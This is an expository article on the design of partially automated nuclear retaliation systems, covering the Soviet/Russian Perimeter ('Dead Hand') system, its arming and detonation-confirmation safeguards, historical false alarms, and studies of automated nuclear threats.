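# Design options for partially automated nuclear retaliation

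## The steps of nuclear retaliation and which of them can be automated

In partially automated nuclear retaliation, a state assigns machines some of the steps between detecting a nuclear attack and answering it, and leaves the rest to people. The idea comes from nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening retaliation the attacker would find unacceptable. The threat is credible only if the state would retaliate even after being struck first, and an attacker who killed the few people entitled to order retaliation might expect none. The best-documented system of this kind is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985 and Russia still operates. Western writers often call it Dead Hand.

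### From detection to launch

Retaliation has six steps: detecting the attack, assessing the reports, deciding on an answer, authorizing it, transmitting the order and launching the weapons.

American satellites first detect the infrared signal of a rocket engine within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then detect the missiles in mid-flight, 10 to 20 minutes after launch (Harvey 2019, *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*). The United States uses both because a fault in an infrared sensor is unlikely to affect the radars too.

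Assessment turns those reports into a judgment about whether an attack is under way, how large it is and who launched it. Machines already do part of this. The Soviet early-warning system classified its own alarms, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Officers at lower command centers may have had to confirm an alarm before the General Staff received it. But in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks it also possible that the system sent the most serious alarms to the General Staff automatically and officers evaluated them afterwards.

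Political leaders decide whether to retaliate. In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use, normally after a conference with advisers. Soviet procedure called for a conference over a dedicated secure network. Historians believe the conference had to include the General Secretary, the minister of defense and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig considers it almost certain that the General Secretary could not give the order alone.

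Authorization turns the decision into an order that the forces can recognize and the equipment can carry out. In peacetime, Soviet combat systems were physically unable to execute a launch order until the leaders sent a preliminary command from their portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases". Transmission then carries the order to the forces by landline, radio, satellite or aircraft. Finally, a crew carries out the launch procedure, or the missile receives the order directly and launches without a crew.

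These steps can happen in a different order, and many of the design options depend on this. The Soviet preliminary command was an authorization that enabled a later launch without ordering one. The leaders could send it when the first alarm came in and put off the decision to launch until they knew whether anything had exploded. Podvig notes that the threshold for sending it was not prohibitively high, because it committed them to so little. Authorization could therefore come before the decision to launch, and someone other than the leaders could make that decision later.

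### Decapitation and the timing of a launch

A decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill the leaders who can order retaliation, or to cut them off from their forces. After such a strike, the sensors still work and many of the weapons survive, but nobody is left to decide on retaliation or authorize it. According to one Soviet document that Podvig cites, only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but those would destroy 80 targets in the United States. For a force planned on that basis, losing the ability to order a launch would have been worse than losing most of the launchers.

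Americans had the same worry. According to Harvey, the Cold War scenario that left a president the least time to decide was a low-flying cruise missile fired at Washington from a quiet submarine near the east coast, followed at once by an attack on American land-based missiles. Missiles launched from Russia would have given about 30 minutes' warning, but the cruise missile would have given little or none. "We never adequately solved this problem", he writes.

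A state can respond without automating anything. It can move its leaders out of the capital, keep command posts in aircraft, or delegate launch authority to officers in advance. It can also change when it plans to launch, and it has three options.

Launch on warning means launching on sensor reports of incoming missiles, before any has exploded. This allows a country to retaliate before a decapitation strike lands, but the decision rests on sensor data alone and must be made very quickly, because strategic missiles fly for only 15 to 30 minutes. Carnegie Endowment (2015) calls this the riskiest scenario, since a provocation or a malfunction could set off a catastrophe.

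Launch under attack means launching after the first explosions are confirmed but while the attack continues. The explosions remove most of the doubt about whether the attack is real, but the order has to get through and the missiles have to leave their silos while warheads are landing around them. When the Soviet Union sought this option in the early 1980s, it had to harden whole missiles, including their electronics, against nuclear blast, and the program reportedly cost as much as the hardened silos of a decade earlier.

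Retaliation after ride-out means launching only after absorbing the attack. It allows the most time for thought but requires the most of the command system, because the people and radio links needed for the order must survive the entire attack.

Writers use the terms for launch timing inconsistently. American writers, including Harvey, often use "launch under attack" to include launch on warning, and Russian writers often apply their own term for launch under attack to launch on warning as well. Carnegie Moscow Center (2015) lists only first strike, launch-on-warning strike and retaliatory strike, so it has no separate category for a launch after the first explosion but before the last.

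The Soviet Union decided around 1970 to ride out an attack before retaliating, after a dispute between missile design bureaus known as the "small civil war". A high-level commission considered launch on warning and rejected it. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so there was little pressure to fire early. Soviet radars had no sites far beyond the country's borders, so they would also have detected an attack too late for anyone to decide in time. Current Russian doctrine is less clear. The 2020 text and its 2024 revision both list reliable data on a launch against Russia among the grounds for nuclear use, which allows for launch on warning. Podvig suspects that Russia still follows the old procedure because the geography has not changed, though he allows that the declared policy may be the real one.

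When a state plans to retaliate largely determines which steps it is tempted to automate. A state that plans to launch on warning has only minutes, so it is tempted to automate assessment. A state that plans to ride out the attack has more time but may have lost its leaders, so it is tempted to automate whatever would replace them.

### Mistaken launch and failed retaliation

Any of these designs can go wrong in two ways. A mistaken launch is one that happens when there has been no nuclear attack, or only an attack that the leaders would not have answered. Soviet leaders, for example, might have chosen not to respond to a single missile, or even a single detonation, on the assumption that it was an accident. A failed retaliation happens when the leaders meant to answer a real attack but the system launches too weak a response or none at all.

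American planners have a similar pair of demands, the "always/never" rule. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) says the forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without presidential authority. The match is imperfect because the rule is about obedience to a leader. A president who orders a launch because of a false alarm has given a valid order, but the launch is still a mistake. Retaliation can also fail without anyone disobeying an order, if decapitation leaves no leader to give one.

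Let A be a real attack that the leaders meant to answer, and L the event that a launch order goes out. The risk of mistaken launch is P(L | not A), and the risk of failed retaliation is P(not L | A). Suppose a design sends the order only when conditions C₁, C₂, … Cₖ all hold. Adding another condition can't increase the risk of mistaken launch and may reduce it, but it can also increase the risk of failed retaliation, which it never reduces. Letting any one of several conditions suffice has the opposite effect. How much a new condition changes each risk depends on how often it fails together with the others.

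A retaliation system also has far more opportunities to launch by mistake than to fail to retaliate. More than 15,000 days have passed since January 1985, and nobody attacked the Soviet Union or Russia with nuclear weapons on any of them. A system left fully enabled throughout could have launched by mistake on any of those days, but would never have had occasion to retaliate. Even a tiny daily probability of error adds up over such a period. Soviet designers did set themselves a strict standard. Gennady Khromov, an official of the Military-Industrial Commission, told Podvig that the probability of an unauthorized launch was to be comparable to that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That standard does not cover a properly authorized launch based on bad information.

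### Who or what carries out each step

Two systems can both be called "partially automated" and have almost nothing in common. A designer can assign each of the six steps to a person, a machine that a person can stop, or a machine alone. That gives 729 possible combinations, though most are pointless.

The middle setting, a machine with a human veto, becomes fully automatic in a decapitation strike, because a veto needs somebody alive, informed and connected, and the strike removes those people. Soviet planners considered a version of Perimeter that, once activated, would have fired its rockets automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a set period. They abandoned it because of the risk that nobody would be able to halt the process, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026). If a person took the machine's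 place, nothing would launch unless that person acted. For a system meant to work after its country's leaders are dead, what happens when nobody intervenes may matter more than how many steps are automatic.

The main options differ in the step they touch and in what they leave to people.

| Design option | Step | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arming by human order in a crisis | Authorize | Blocks later steps until the order arrives | Leaders give or withhold preliminary authorization |
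| Detonation confirmation | Detect, assess | Registers nuclear explosions on the country's territory | Officers may check the reports |
| Sensor voting | Assess | Counts how many sensors report an attack | Designers fix the required number beforehand |
| Machine-learned assessment | Assess | Estimates from many kinds of data whether an attack has happened | Officers accept or reject the estimate, if they have time |
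| Transfer to a reserve crew | Decide | Registers the leadership's silence and enables the crew's controls | The crew sends the launch order or does not |
| Automatic relay | Transmit, launch | Carries the order to missiles, which may fire without crews | Somebody gives the order to be relayed |

A step assigned to a person may still involve no judgment. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) asks whether it matters how the key turns at a reserve command post if the rule is to launch once certain conditions hold. An officer could turn the key on seeing a red light, or the signal behind the light could go straight to the circuit. Podvig would worry more about automating earlier steps, namely the assessment of warning data and, for Russia, the issuing of the preliminary command.

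Podvig may be underrating the officer. He retells a case from the memoirs of the Soviet command system in which the Rocket Forces' command center issued a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognized the error and did nothing. Circuits wired to act on the command would have done so in every division. The command was not a launch order, and one episode is not enough to estimate how often people catch such mistakes, but it shows that a person at a seemingly mechanical step can sometimes provide a check that isn't in the rules.

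### Perimeter

Perimeter is a system for getting a launch order to Soviet, now Russian, nuclear forces after an attack has destroyed the leadership or the ordinary communication lines. Development began in 1974. Its command rockets, missiles that carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead, had seven test flights from 1979 to 1986, of which six succeeded and one partly succeeded. The system entered service in January 1985, before the tests had finished. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes an exercise on November 13, 1984, in which American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart and at first saw nothing unusual.

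If contact with the leaders fails, officers in a protected command post, the reserve crew, may send the launch order themselves, subject to three conditions:

- preliminary authorization
- loss of contact with the leadership
- reports of nuclear detonations on the country's territory

The name "Perimeter" is used for two things, which explains some of the disagreement over how automatic the system is. In the narrow sense, it is the set of command rockets, a backup means of communication. In the wider sense, which is the one that matters for automation, it also includes the command posts and the rules under which they may act. Podvig's 2006 statement that Perimeter has no automatic response, quoted by The Insider, refers to the rockets. It is compatible with what he wrote in 2026, that the wider procedure could in principle run with no human input after the preliminary command.

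The evidence about this famous system is thin. The most detailed account is *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003) by Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who had worked on Soviet command systems. Podvig uses the term "preliminary command" for what Yarynich describes as two separate commands. A widely read 2009 *Wired* article rests on an interview with Yarynich, as IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* points out, so it is not an independent source.

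Much of the remaining evidence about the Soviet system is recollection. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, which Hines, Mishulovich and Shull prepared for an American defense contractor, collects testimony from former Soviet officials who disagreed on basic points. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described a system that would launch everything automatically once somebody had activated it in a crisis. Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee adviser, said it was working by the early 1980s, some years before the official date. Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, said that engineers designed an automatic system but Marshal Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Western accounts have changed too. Blair wrote in 1993 that warheads would launch automatically once the commanders were dead, but by 2007 he was calling the system semi-automatic.

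Few documents are available, but one shows that in 1985 a Central Committee official complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system was not getting enough attention. This suggests that the Soviet Union did not yet have such a system. Podvig concludes from the Soviet documents that the command system never operated in a fully automated mode. He considers it unknown how much freedom the reserve crew had.

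There is better evidence that Perimeter still exists. Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in a 2011 newspaper interview that it was on combat duty and could pass orders by rocket to launchers that had lost contact, according to Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă" a Rusiei*. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, invoked the Dead Hand in a public exchange with President Trump in summer 2025, and Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions in response. Medvedev's remark was a threat and included no information about how the system works.

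In September 2026, *The Sunday Times*, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Russian Dossier Center published an investigation of Object 1335, an underground command post inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. Procurement records showed heavy construction from 2018, with about 20,000 metric tons of steel and at least 24 underground chambers. The investigators called it a revival of Dead Hand. Podvig accepts that the construction took place but argues that it isn't a revival, because the system was never switched off. According to a poster that the Dossier Center found, the site was first proposed in the late 1970s and construction began in 1982.

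The same investigation found statements by Russian officers about the facility. According to The Insider, a colonel wrote in 2025 that it had gone on combat duty in 2023, after years of trial operation. V. G. Khalin, a retired general who took part in the upgrade, wrote in 2026 that the facility was technically capable of an automatic retaliatory strike. Podvig replies that this capability existed in the 1980s too. Khalin describes only what the equipment can do, and no public document shows which mode Russia uses.

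## Switching the system on only in a crisis, by human order

Khalin describes the facility under Kosvinsky Kamen as able to retaliate automatically, but even a facility like that does nothing until somebody switches it on. In the Soviet system, switching it on required the leaders' preliminary authorization. This is the simplest safeguard in Perimeter and the only one the political leaders operate themselves, though they have to use it early, when they know least about what is happening.

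### Arming and reset

In Podvig's account, preliminary authorization opens the channels through which a launch order can physically travel, so that the leaders can use them if they decide to launch. It also gives the reserve crew its conditional authority to issue the order.

Giving the preliminary authorization is different from raising the alert level, though the two are easily confused. The General Staff could probably bring the forces and command centers to higher readiness by itself, but only the national leadership could give the preliminary authorization. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault automatically generated a mistaken alert order that went to about thirty command centers, nearly all of which ignored it. Yarynich's book calls this order a preliminary command, but Podvig explains that the book uses the term in a different sense. The episode therefore doesn't show that a fault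 could arm the system.

Yarynich gave two accounts of what happens after arming. In his book, the system looks for nuclear explosions and returns to its initial state if it finds none within a set time. He gave the journalist Nicholas Thompson a longer sequence for the 2009 *Wired* article. Once an official has switched the system on, sensors look for an explosion on Soviet soil. If they detect one, the equipment checks whether any line to the General Staff's war room still works. A working line suggests that somebody who can order retaliation is alive, so the system shuts down if a further period passes without more signs of attack. Thompson puts that period at 15 minutes to an hour. If the lines are dead, launch authority passes at once to whoever is on duty in the bunker.

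Thompson gave a shorter version in an NPR interview carried by KPBS (2009), saying that the system shuts off once it reaches the leaders. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) also begins with officials turning the system on, but it relies on Thompson, so its agreement with his account adds little evidence.

The clock described in the book presumably starts when the system is armed and covers an ordinary false alarm, in which nothing explodes. The clock described in *Wired* starts only after an apparent explosion and covers the case in which the leaders have survived it. A single system could have both. With only the second clock, the system would stay on after an ordinary false alarm unless the leaders remembered to switch it off.

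If the first clock switched the system off 15 minutes after arming, the system could be off before the first warhead landed, because a missile fired from the United States takes about 30 minutes to reach Russia. A longer setting avoids this but leaves the system on for longer after every false alarm.

### An earlier decision with less at stake

Leaders can give the preliminary authorization on a single alarm or on political tension alone, because it only makes a launch possible. They would want stronger evidence for a launch, since a mistaken launch does more harm than a mistaken authorization.

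A small calculation shows how far this could lower their threshold. Let p be the probability, in the leaders' judgment, that the attack is real. Let M be the harm they attach to a mistaken launch and F the harm they attach to a failed retaliation. Suppose first that they must launch now or lose the chance. Launching looks better to them when pF > (1 − p)M, which means when

p > M / (M + F).

If they consider the two harms equal, they launch when they think an attack more likely than not. Now suppose they can arm instead, and let q be the probability that the later safeguards wrongly allow a launch after a false alarm. Arming looks better than doing nothing when

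p > qM / (qM + F).

If the harms are equal and q is one in a thousand, the threshold falls from 50 percent to about 0.1 percent. Leaders who trusted the later safeguards that much could reasonably arm the system on almost any alarm. But if q were actually one in ten, the right threshold would be about 9 percent, and they would unknowingly be arming the system far too readily.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out any direct harm from arming the system, such as frightening the other side. It also assumes that an armed system always retaliates when it should. But the general relation holds under less simplified assumptions. The better leaders believe the later safeguards to be, the less evidence they need before relying on them.

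### Whether arming calms leaders

Yarynich thought this low threshold was an advantage. A leader who received a warning could arm the system and wait, knowing that his own death would not prevent retaliation, so he would not need to launch on information that might be wrong. Alexander Zheleznyakov, whom Thompson also quotes in *Wired*, said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

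Thompson accepts the argument. On NPR he described Soviet leaders who believe they have ten minutes to respond before they die, when their radars may have detected only a flock of geese. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait and find out. His sense was that the system had made the world safer.

Thompson also used the argument to explain why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, saying in the KPBS interview that its builders meant it to restrain Soviet leaders more than American ones. He gave two other reasons: Soviet officials were so secretive that they didn't even tell their own arms negotiators, and Americans who knew about the system might have found a way to disable or trick it. The interviewer, Guy Raz, was doubtful because the United States had publicized its missile defense program as a deterrent. Thompson replied that the Soviets thought very differently about deterrence.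 The secrecy is consistent with a system meant to restrain its owners, since it could reassure them without anyone else knowing about it. But the secrecy is weak evidence for the calming argument, because habit and fear of sabotage would be enough to explain it. Yarynich helped build Perimeter, but a frightened leader might not act as its builders intended.

Arming the system can restrain only a leader who might otherwise launch on warning, and the Soviet Union had rejected launch on warning around 1970. Podvig argues that Soviet leaders were under no pressure to use their missiles or lose them, because they planned to retaliate against a fairly small set of targets with whatever survived. If he is right, they had little reason to launch in haste, so arming the system would have done little to restrain them.

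The two positions are closer than they look, because a plan to ride out an attack depends on leaders' confidence that an order will still get out afterwards. Leaders who lost that confidence during an alarm could abandon the plan, since the command system technically allowed a launch on warning data alone. Perimeter gave them a reason to keep to it. The calming argument is more convincing as a claim that Perimeter supported an existing policy than as a claim that it restrained leaders who were ready to launch.

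The same relief could make arming too easy. David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the Soviet arms program, says arming the system lets a leader pass the decision to somebody else when he doesn't know whether missiles are coming. An uncertain leader might welcome that more than he should. If he arms the system on a false alarm, the later safeguards have to prevent a mistaken launch. He is still one of those safeguards for as long as he can be reached. During that time the reserve crew has no authority to launch, and any decision based on a false report of an explosion would be his own. The danger is greatest if the communication lines also fail.

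### The alarms of 1983 and 1995

Two false alarms are the usual evidence of how close the Soviet and Russian command system came to a mistaken launch. They are also evidence of how readily leaders take the preliminary step.

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the early-warning satellite command center at Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow. The United States was then preparing to deploy Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The satellite system had entered service only the previous December. Its computer reported one launch from American territory and, a few minutes later, several more, which it classified as a missile attack.

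The alarm went up the chain of command automatically. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the visual satellite image did not show the launches. Petrov reported the alarm as false. By his own account, he reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve more than a handful of missiles, and that the system was too new to trust. A commission later reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

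The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig's website, praises Petrov's judgment but rejects the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war. Three higher command centers, those of the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff, stood between Petrov and any action. Even if all three had believed the alarm, the General Staff and the political leaders would at most have issued the preliminary command. A launch would still have required real explosions on Soviet territory.

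Bruce Blair disagreed, arguing that top leaders told of an attack, with only a couple of minutes to decide, would have chosen to retaliate. The disagreement is about whether leaders under that pressure would have followed the procedure. Podvig has the better evidence on what the procedure was, and he finds no sign that the higher command centers were ready to treat the alarm as real. But the leaders did not have to make that decision that night, and he concedes on his website that we don't know what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Even the date is not entirely certain, since one semi-official Russian history places the episode in July.

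Perimeter contributed little to the outcome. It did not formally enter service until January 1985, so a preliminary command in 1983 would have enabled the leaders' own launch order and perhaps nothing more. If Podvig is right, the plan to wait for explosions before launching protected the Soviet Union from a mistaken launch.

Perimeter was in service on the morning of January 25, 1995, when scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. The rocket flew towards the North Pole, climbed to about 1,500 kilometers and came into view of the Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk. Norway had given notice of the launch, but Podvig thinks the radar operators, and perhaps their command center, never received it. The rocket was also much larger than anything launched from the site before. By all indications, the early-warning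 system generated an alarm.

Accounts of what followed differ. In the dramatic version, from the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, alerts go off on the nuclear suitcases of President Yeltsin, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. The three men hold an emergency teleconference and follow the rocket on their terminals, and the strategic forces receive a signal to raise their readiness. The crisis ends after about eight minutes.

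Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his suitcase, but Podvig doubts it. No informed, disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on January 25, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin the day after. The first press reports were also unreliable. The Interfax news agency reported that missile defenses had shot the rocket down, although Russia had none in the region, and withdrew the story about an hour later.

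The dispute matters less for arming than it seems, because even the dramatic version does not include the system being armed. Arming requires a preliminary authorization, which is different from a signal to raise readiness, and Podvig knows of no account in which the leaders gave that authorization.

Podvig reports that two less famous false alarms also did not set the retaliation procedure in motion. In January 1978 the commander of a radar unit in the Far East, showing his equipment to a visiting party official, ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The General Staff received a warning of a missile attack from China, which the early-warning army cancelled about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 a radar computer treated an American missile path meant for calibration as real.

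None of the four alarms is known to have led leaders to arm the system, but this is only weak evidence against the worry that they would arm it too readily. The record is fragmentary, and none of the alarms came during a war with a nuclear-armed opponent. Petrov doubted his screen partly because a surprise attack made no political sense. An officer who saw the same screen during a war between Russia and NATO would not have that reason for doubt. Operators also discounted alarms because they knew the equipment was unreliable, so a better warning system might make leaders quicker to arm.

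### Arming too late, by mistake or for too long

To arm the system, the leaders must receive the alarm, confer and send the command before the first warhead kills them. If they don't, the reserve crew never gets its authority, and that one omission is enough to make retaliation fail, even if the sensors, the bunker and the command rockets all survive.

In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, warned that Perimeter might become ineffective. The United States had just announced that it would leave the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had eliminated American and Soviet short- and medium-range ground-launched missiles. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* explains that such missiles could reach the Russian heartland from Germany or Poland. They would arrive much sooner than missiles from the United States, and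 Russia's leaders might have no time to confer. The same worry had arisen in 1983, when the United States was about to deploy the Pershing II in Europe.

A state can avoid arming the system too late by arming it before any alarm, as soon as a crisis looks serious. But the system may then stay armed for days or weeks with no evidence of an attack.

The risk this adds depends on how long the system is armed. About 360,000 hours have passed since January 1985. If ten false alarms had each led to an hour of arming, the system would have been armed for ten of those hours. They would be unusually dangerous hours, since a crisis brings more alarms and more broken communications. But even if each were a thousand times as dangerous as an ordinary hour, a permanently armed system would still have carried about 37 times the total risk. Keeping the system armed through one 13-day crisis would add 312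 hours, about thirty times as many as the ten alarms. Arming only in a crisis is therefore much safer than permanent arming if the crisis is short or the reset works. However, a leader who fears a sudden attack has strong reason to keep renewing the authorization or to have somebody turn the reset off.

A false alarm inside the armed system is a separate danger from a false alarm that leads to arming. RAND, an American research organization, identifies three main routes to inadvertent nuclear war: a false indication of attack by Dead Hand, a false alarm from the early-warning system, and the escalation of a conventional conflict near Russia. RAND draws each as a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the failures that could cause it, and assumes that Dead Hand can launch without orders from the leadership at the time. If leaders must first arm the system, the routes are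 connected, because a conventional war or an early-warning alarm would lead them to arm it. A false indication by Dead Hand is therefore most likely to matter when one of the other two dangers is already present.

### Arming as a signal

An adversary may mistake arming the system for preparation to attack. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists steps Russia can take when a crisis makes a nuclear strike seem possible, including sending mobile missiles out of their bases and submarines to sea, moving nuclear weapons to the bombers, and activating reserve command centers and communication channels. These steps help the forces survive an attack, but they would also make sense for a state about to start a war, because it would expect retaliation. The other side may not be able to see the preliminary authorization itself, but it can see much of what is likely to accompany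 it.

The Soviet Union did little to encourage a harmless interpretation. Podvig notes that it never tried to explain to the United States that its procedures relied on delay and retaliation. He doubts an explanation would have worked, since Americans were very skeptical of the Soviet pledge in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. George Shultz, the secretary of state when Perimeter entered service, did not know it existed.

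At least one Soviet official wanted to tell the adversary when the system was switched on. The 1985 Central Committee document on fully automated retaliation came from Oleg Belyakov, who headed the committee's Military Industry Department. He proposed that the top command activate the system in a crisis, adding in parentheses "with a notification to the adversary". The Russian Nuclear Forces Project published the passage in 2006 under the title *Dr. Strangelove Meets Reality*, after Stanley Kubrick's film. In the film, a doomsday machine fails to deter anyone because its owners have not yet announced it. The Soviet leadership did not take up Belyakov's idea.

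Telling the other side that the system is on helps deterrence, because an attacker who knows that killing the leaders will not prevent retaliation has less reason to try. But if the attacker has never heard of the system, a crisis is a bad time to reveal it. The message could be mistaken for a bluff or an ultimatum, and it would invite the attempts at sabotage that Thompson thought the secrecy was meant to prevent. It would also make the reset harder to use, because leaders would have to announce that the system was off again, perhaps while the other side was still on alert. Notification therefore somewhat weakens the calming argument, which depends on switching the system on being a quiet, reversible step.

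Announced automation may also be useful for extortion. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that a state can make a reckless threat believable by giving up some control over whether it carries the threat out. A leader might back down from using nuclear weapons because the result would be suicidal. Handing the launch to a computer could make the threat more credible, because that fear would not stop the launch unless somebody programmed an equivalent into the computer.

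Three preregistered survey experiments tested this, one on British members of Parliament and two on representative samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries, including the United Kingdom, against giving Estonia certain kinds of military help. The warning varied at random. Some respondents read an ambiguous threat that did not mention nuclear use. Others read an explicit nuclear threat, which Russia would carry out by either automated or non-automated means. The experiments then measured how likely respondents thought nuclear use was if NATO ignored the warning, and how willing they were to give in.

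Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and more effective than ambiguous ones. Each of the three studies also produced some evidence that automated threats were more credible, more effective or both, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". A planner who automated a launch system to gain credibility would be relying on a benefit that did not appear consistently across samples and measures.

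In the public samples, the automated threat also had drawbacks. Compared with an ambiguous threat, it made respondents see Russia as more threatening, favor higher military spending and support nuclear disarmament less. The automated threat was also explicit, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the reaction was due to automation. A less confounded result is that members of the public thought an automated threat was more likely than a non-automated one to end in accidental nuclear use, while members of Parliament did not. If other policymakers share the MPs' view, the people best placed to respond to an armed system may worry less about its errors than the public does.

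These experiments tested coercive threats, not retaliation after decapitation. In the Estonian scenario, the doubt is whether Russia would be willing to use nuclear weapons over a conventional war it had started. After a decapitation strike, few people would doubt a state's willingness to retaliate, but they might doubt that anyone was left who could give the order. Perimeter removes that second doubt, whether or not automation also reduces doubts about willingness. The respondents were also judging a threat against their own country, so their answers cannot show whether arming such a system makes a leader calmer. The experiments do suggest another motive for switching one on. A government that believed in the coercive effect might arm its system, and make sure everyone knew, even when it feared no attack.

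## Requiring proof that nuclear weapons have exploded

An armed system should launch only if an attack arrives. Perimeter's main protection against launching without one is detonation confirmation, the rule that no launch order may go out until sensors indicate nuclear explosions on the country's territory. A false missile warning can frighten leaders into arming the system, but it doesn't satisfy this rule because no warheads explode.

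According to Podvig, after the preliminary command, the Soviet General Staff's command center waited for confirmation, normally a detected explosion, before the leaders decided whether to launch. The same confirmation was one of the reserve crew's three conditions.

The rule was stricter for the crew than for the leaders, who could technically launch on warning data alone. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes equipment that blocked the leaders' order until the early-warning system sent a "missile attack" signal. This signal normally required satellites to detect the launches and radars to confirm them. For a first strike, the General Staff's command post would have had to generate it manually, on the orders of the supreme commander and the minister of defense. The chapter also describes launch on warning as the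 main Soviet option, but Podvig's 2025 paper contradicts this. In both accounts, the reserve crew could not act without nuclear explosions.

### What the sensors register

A nuclear explosion gives off light, a radio pulse and nuclear radiation. It also sends a shock through the ground and a pressure wave through the air. These signals travel at very different speeds, and each can resemble a signal from another natural or man-made source. The figures below are approximate and depend on the size and height of the explosion.

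| Signal | Time to cover 1,000 km | Range of detection | What else can look like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash of light | A few thousandths of a second | Tens of kilometers for a sensor on the ground, tens of thousands from orbit | Lightning, reflected sunlight, a small particle hitting the satellite |
| Radio pulse | A few thousandths of a second | Hundreds to thousands of kilometers | Lightning |
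| Ground shock | About 2 minutes | Thousands of kilometers for an underground explosion, much less for one in the air | Earthquakes, mine blasting |
| Pressure wave | About 50 minutes | Thousands of kilometers for a large explosion | Meteors, volcanoes, large chemical explosions |
| Nuclear radiation | Air absorbs the first burst long before that; fallout takes many hours | A few kilometers near the ground, much farther in space | Reactor accidents, particles from the sun |

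Light is the most useful signal for a system that must act while the attack continues. Ground shock is slower but still fast enough, since a two-minute delay is short compared with a 30-minute missile flight. A pressure wave from 1,000 kilometers away might arrive after the attack had ended, so it could support only retaliation after ride-out.

The flash also registers on a light sensor as a short pulse followed by a longer one. The expanding shock wave glows at first and then, as it cools, briefly hides the hotter fireball inside it. When the shock wave turns transparent, the fireball shines through. Clarence Deibert, who designed an American detector in the early 1960s, wrote that this pattern distinguished a nuclear explosion from every natural source of thermal radiation.

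Each kind of sensor also has blind spots. An explosion in space produces almost no ground shock, although it can disrupt communications over a wide area. If an attacker killed the leaders with conventional weapons, no detonation sensor would react, and the rule would stop the reserve crew from retaliating. That is the right result if the leaders meant to answer only nuclear attacks. But according to the 2001 chapter, Russian doctrine allowed for a nuclear first strike after an attack on key parts of the early-warning or command system, so the rule could cause a failed retaliation after a conventional attack of that kind.

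Little is publicly known about Perimeter's sensors. The chapter calls them the "nuclear attack identification system" and says that it apparently includes detectors for seismic signals and other effects of nuclear explosions. The United States has published much more about its own sensors.

### The American Bomb Alarm System

The telegraph company Western Union began designing the Bomb Alarm System for the U.S. Air Force in 1959. The system was meant to show commanders whether nuclear weapons had exploded in the United States or at its distant early-warning radars. According to *Atomic Bomb Alarm*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, this information would help leaders choose a response and avoid launching by mistake. The museum dates the system's operation from 1961 to 1967. According to a declassified history by NORAD, the American and Canadian air defense command, the complete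 system became operational on September 1, 1962, with sensors at 98 locations in the continental United States and at the radar sites at Thule in Greenland and Clear in Alaska.

The sensors were small white canisters on telegraph poles and buildings, each with a photocell behind a lens. Engineers placed them in triangles around each city or base, several miles apart, so that if an explosion destroyed one, the other two could report it (Atlas Obscura's *In the 1960s, Telegraph Poles Were Equipped With Nuclear Bomb Alarms*). Each canister continuously sent a tone over a commercial telephone or telegraph line, and the tone kept a light green on display maps at the Pentagon and other headquarters. If the photocell detected the double pulse, the canister sent two different tones in quick succession before the blast reached it, and the light turned red.

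The light turned yellow if a sensor stopped working or lost contact, according to an account published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. Without this third color, the system would have had to treat a dead line as either safety or an explosion, and commanders could not have seen that they didn't know which it was.

The museum says that lightning, sunlight and electrical surges did not affect the sensors. It also describes two weaknesses: the system gave no advance warning, and it depended on commercial lines that an attack could damage.

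The Defense Department wanted a second network that did not rely on light alone. NORAD's history describes a prototype around Washington with seismic, optical and electromagnetic sensors at four sites and a center to process their data. It was meant to give "positive information" of a nuclear explosion, and the planned national version would also have supplied data for fallout warnings and damage assessment. By the end of 1962, the plan for the national version had been sent back for further study.

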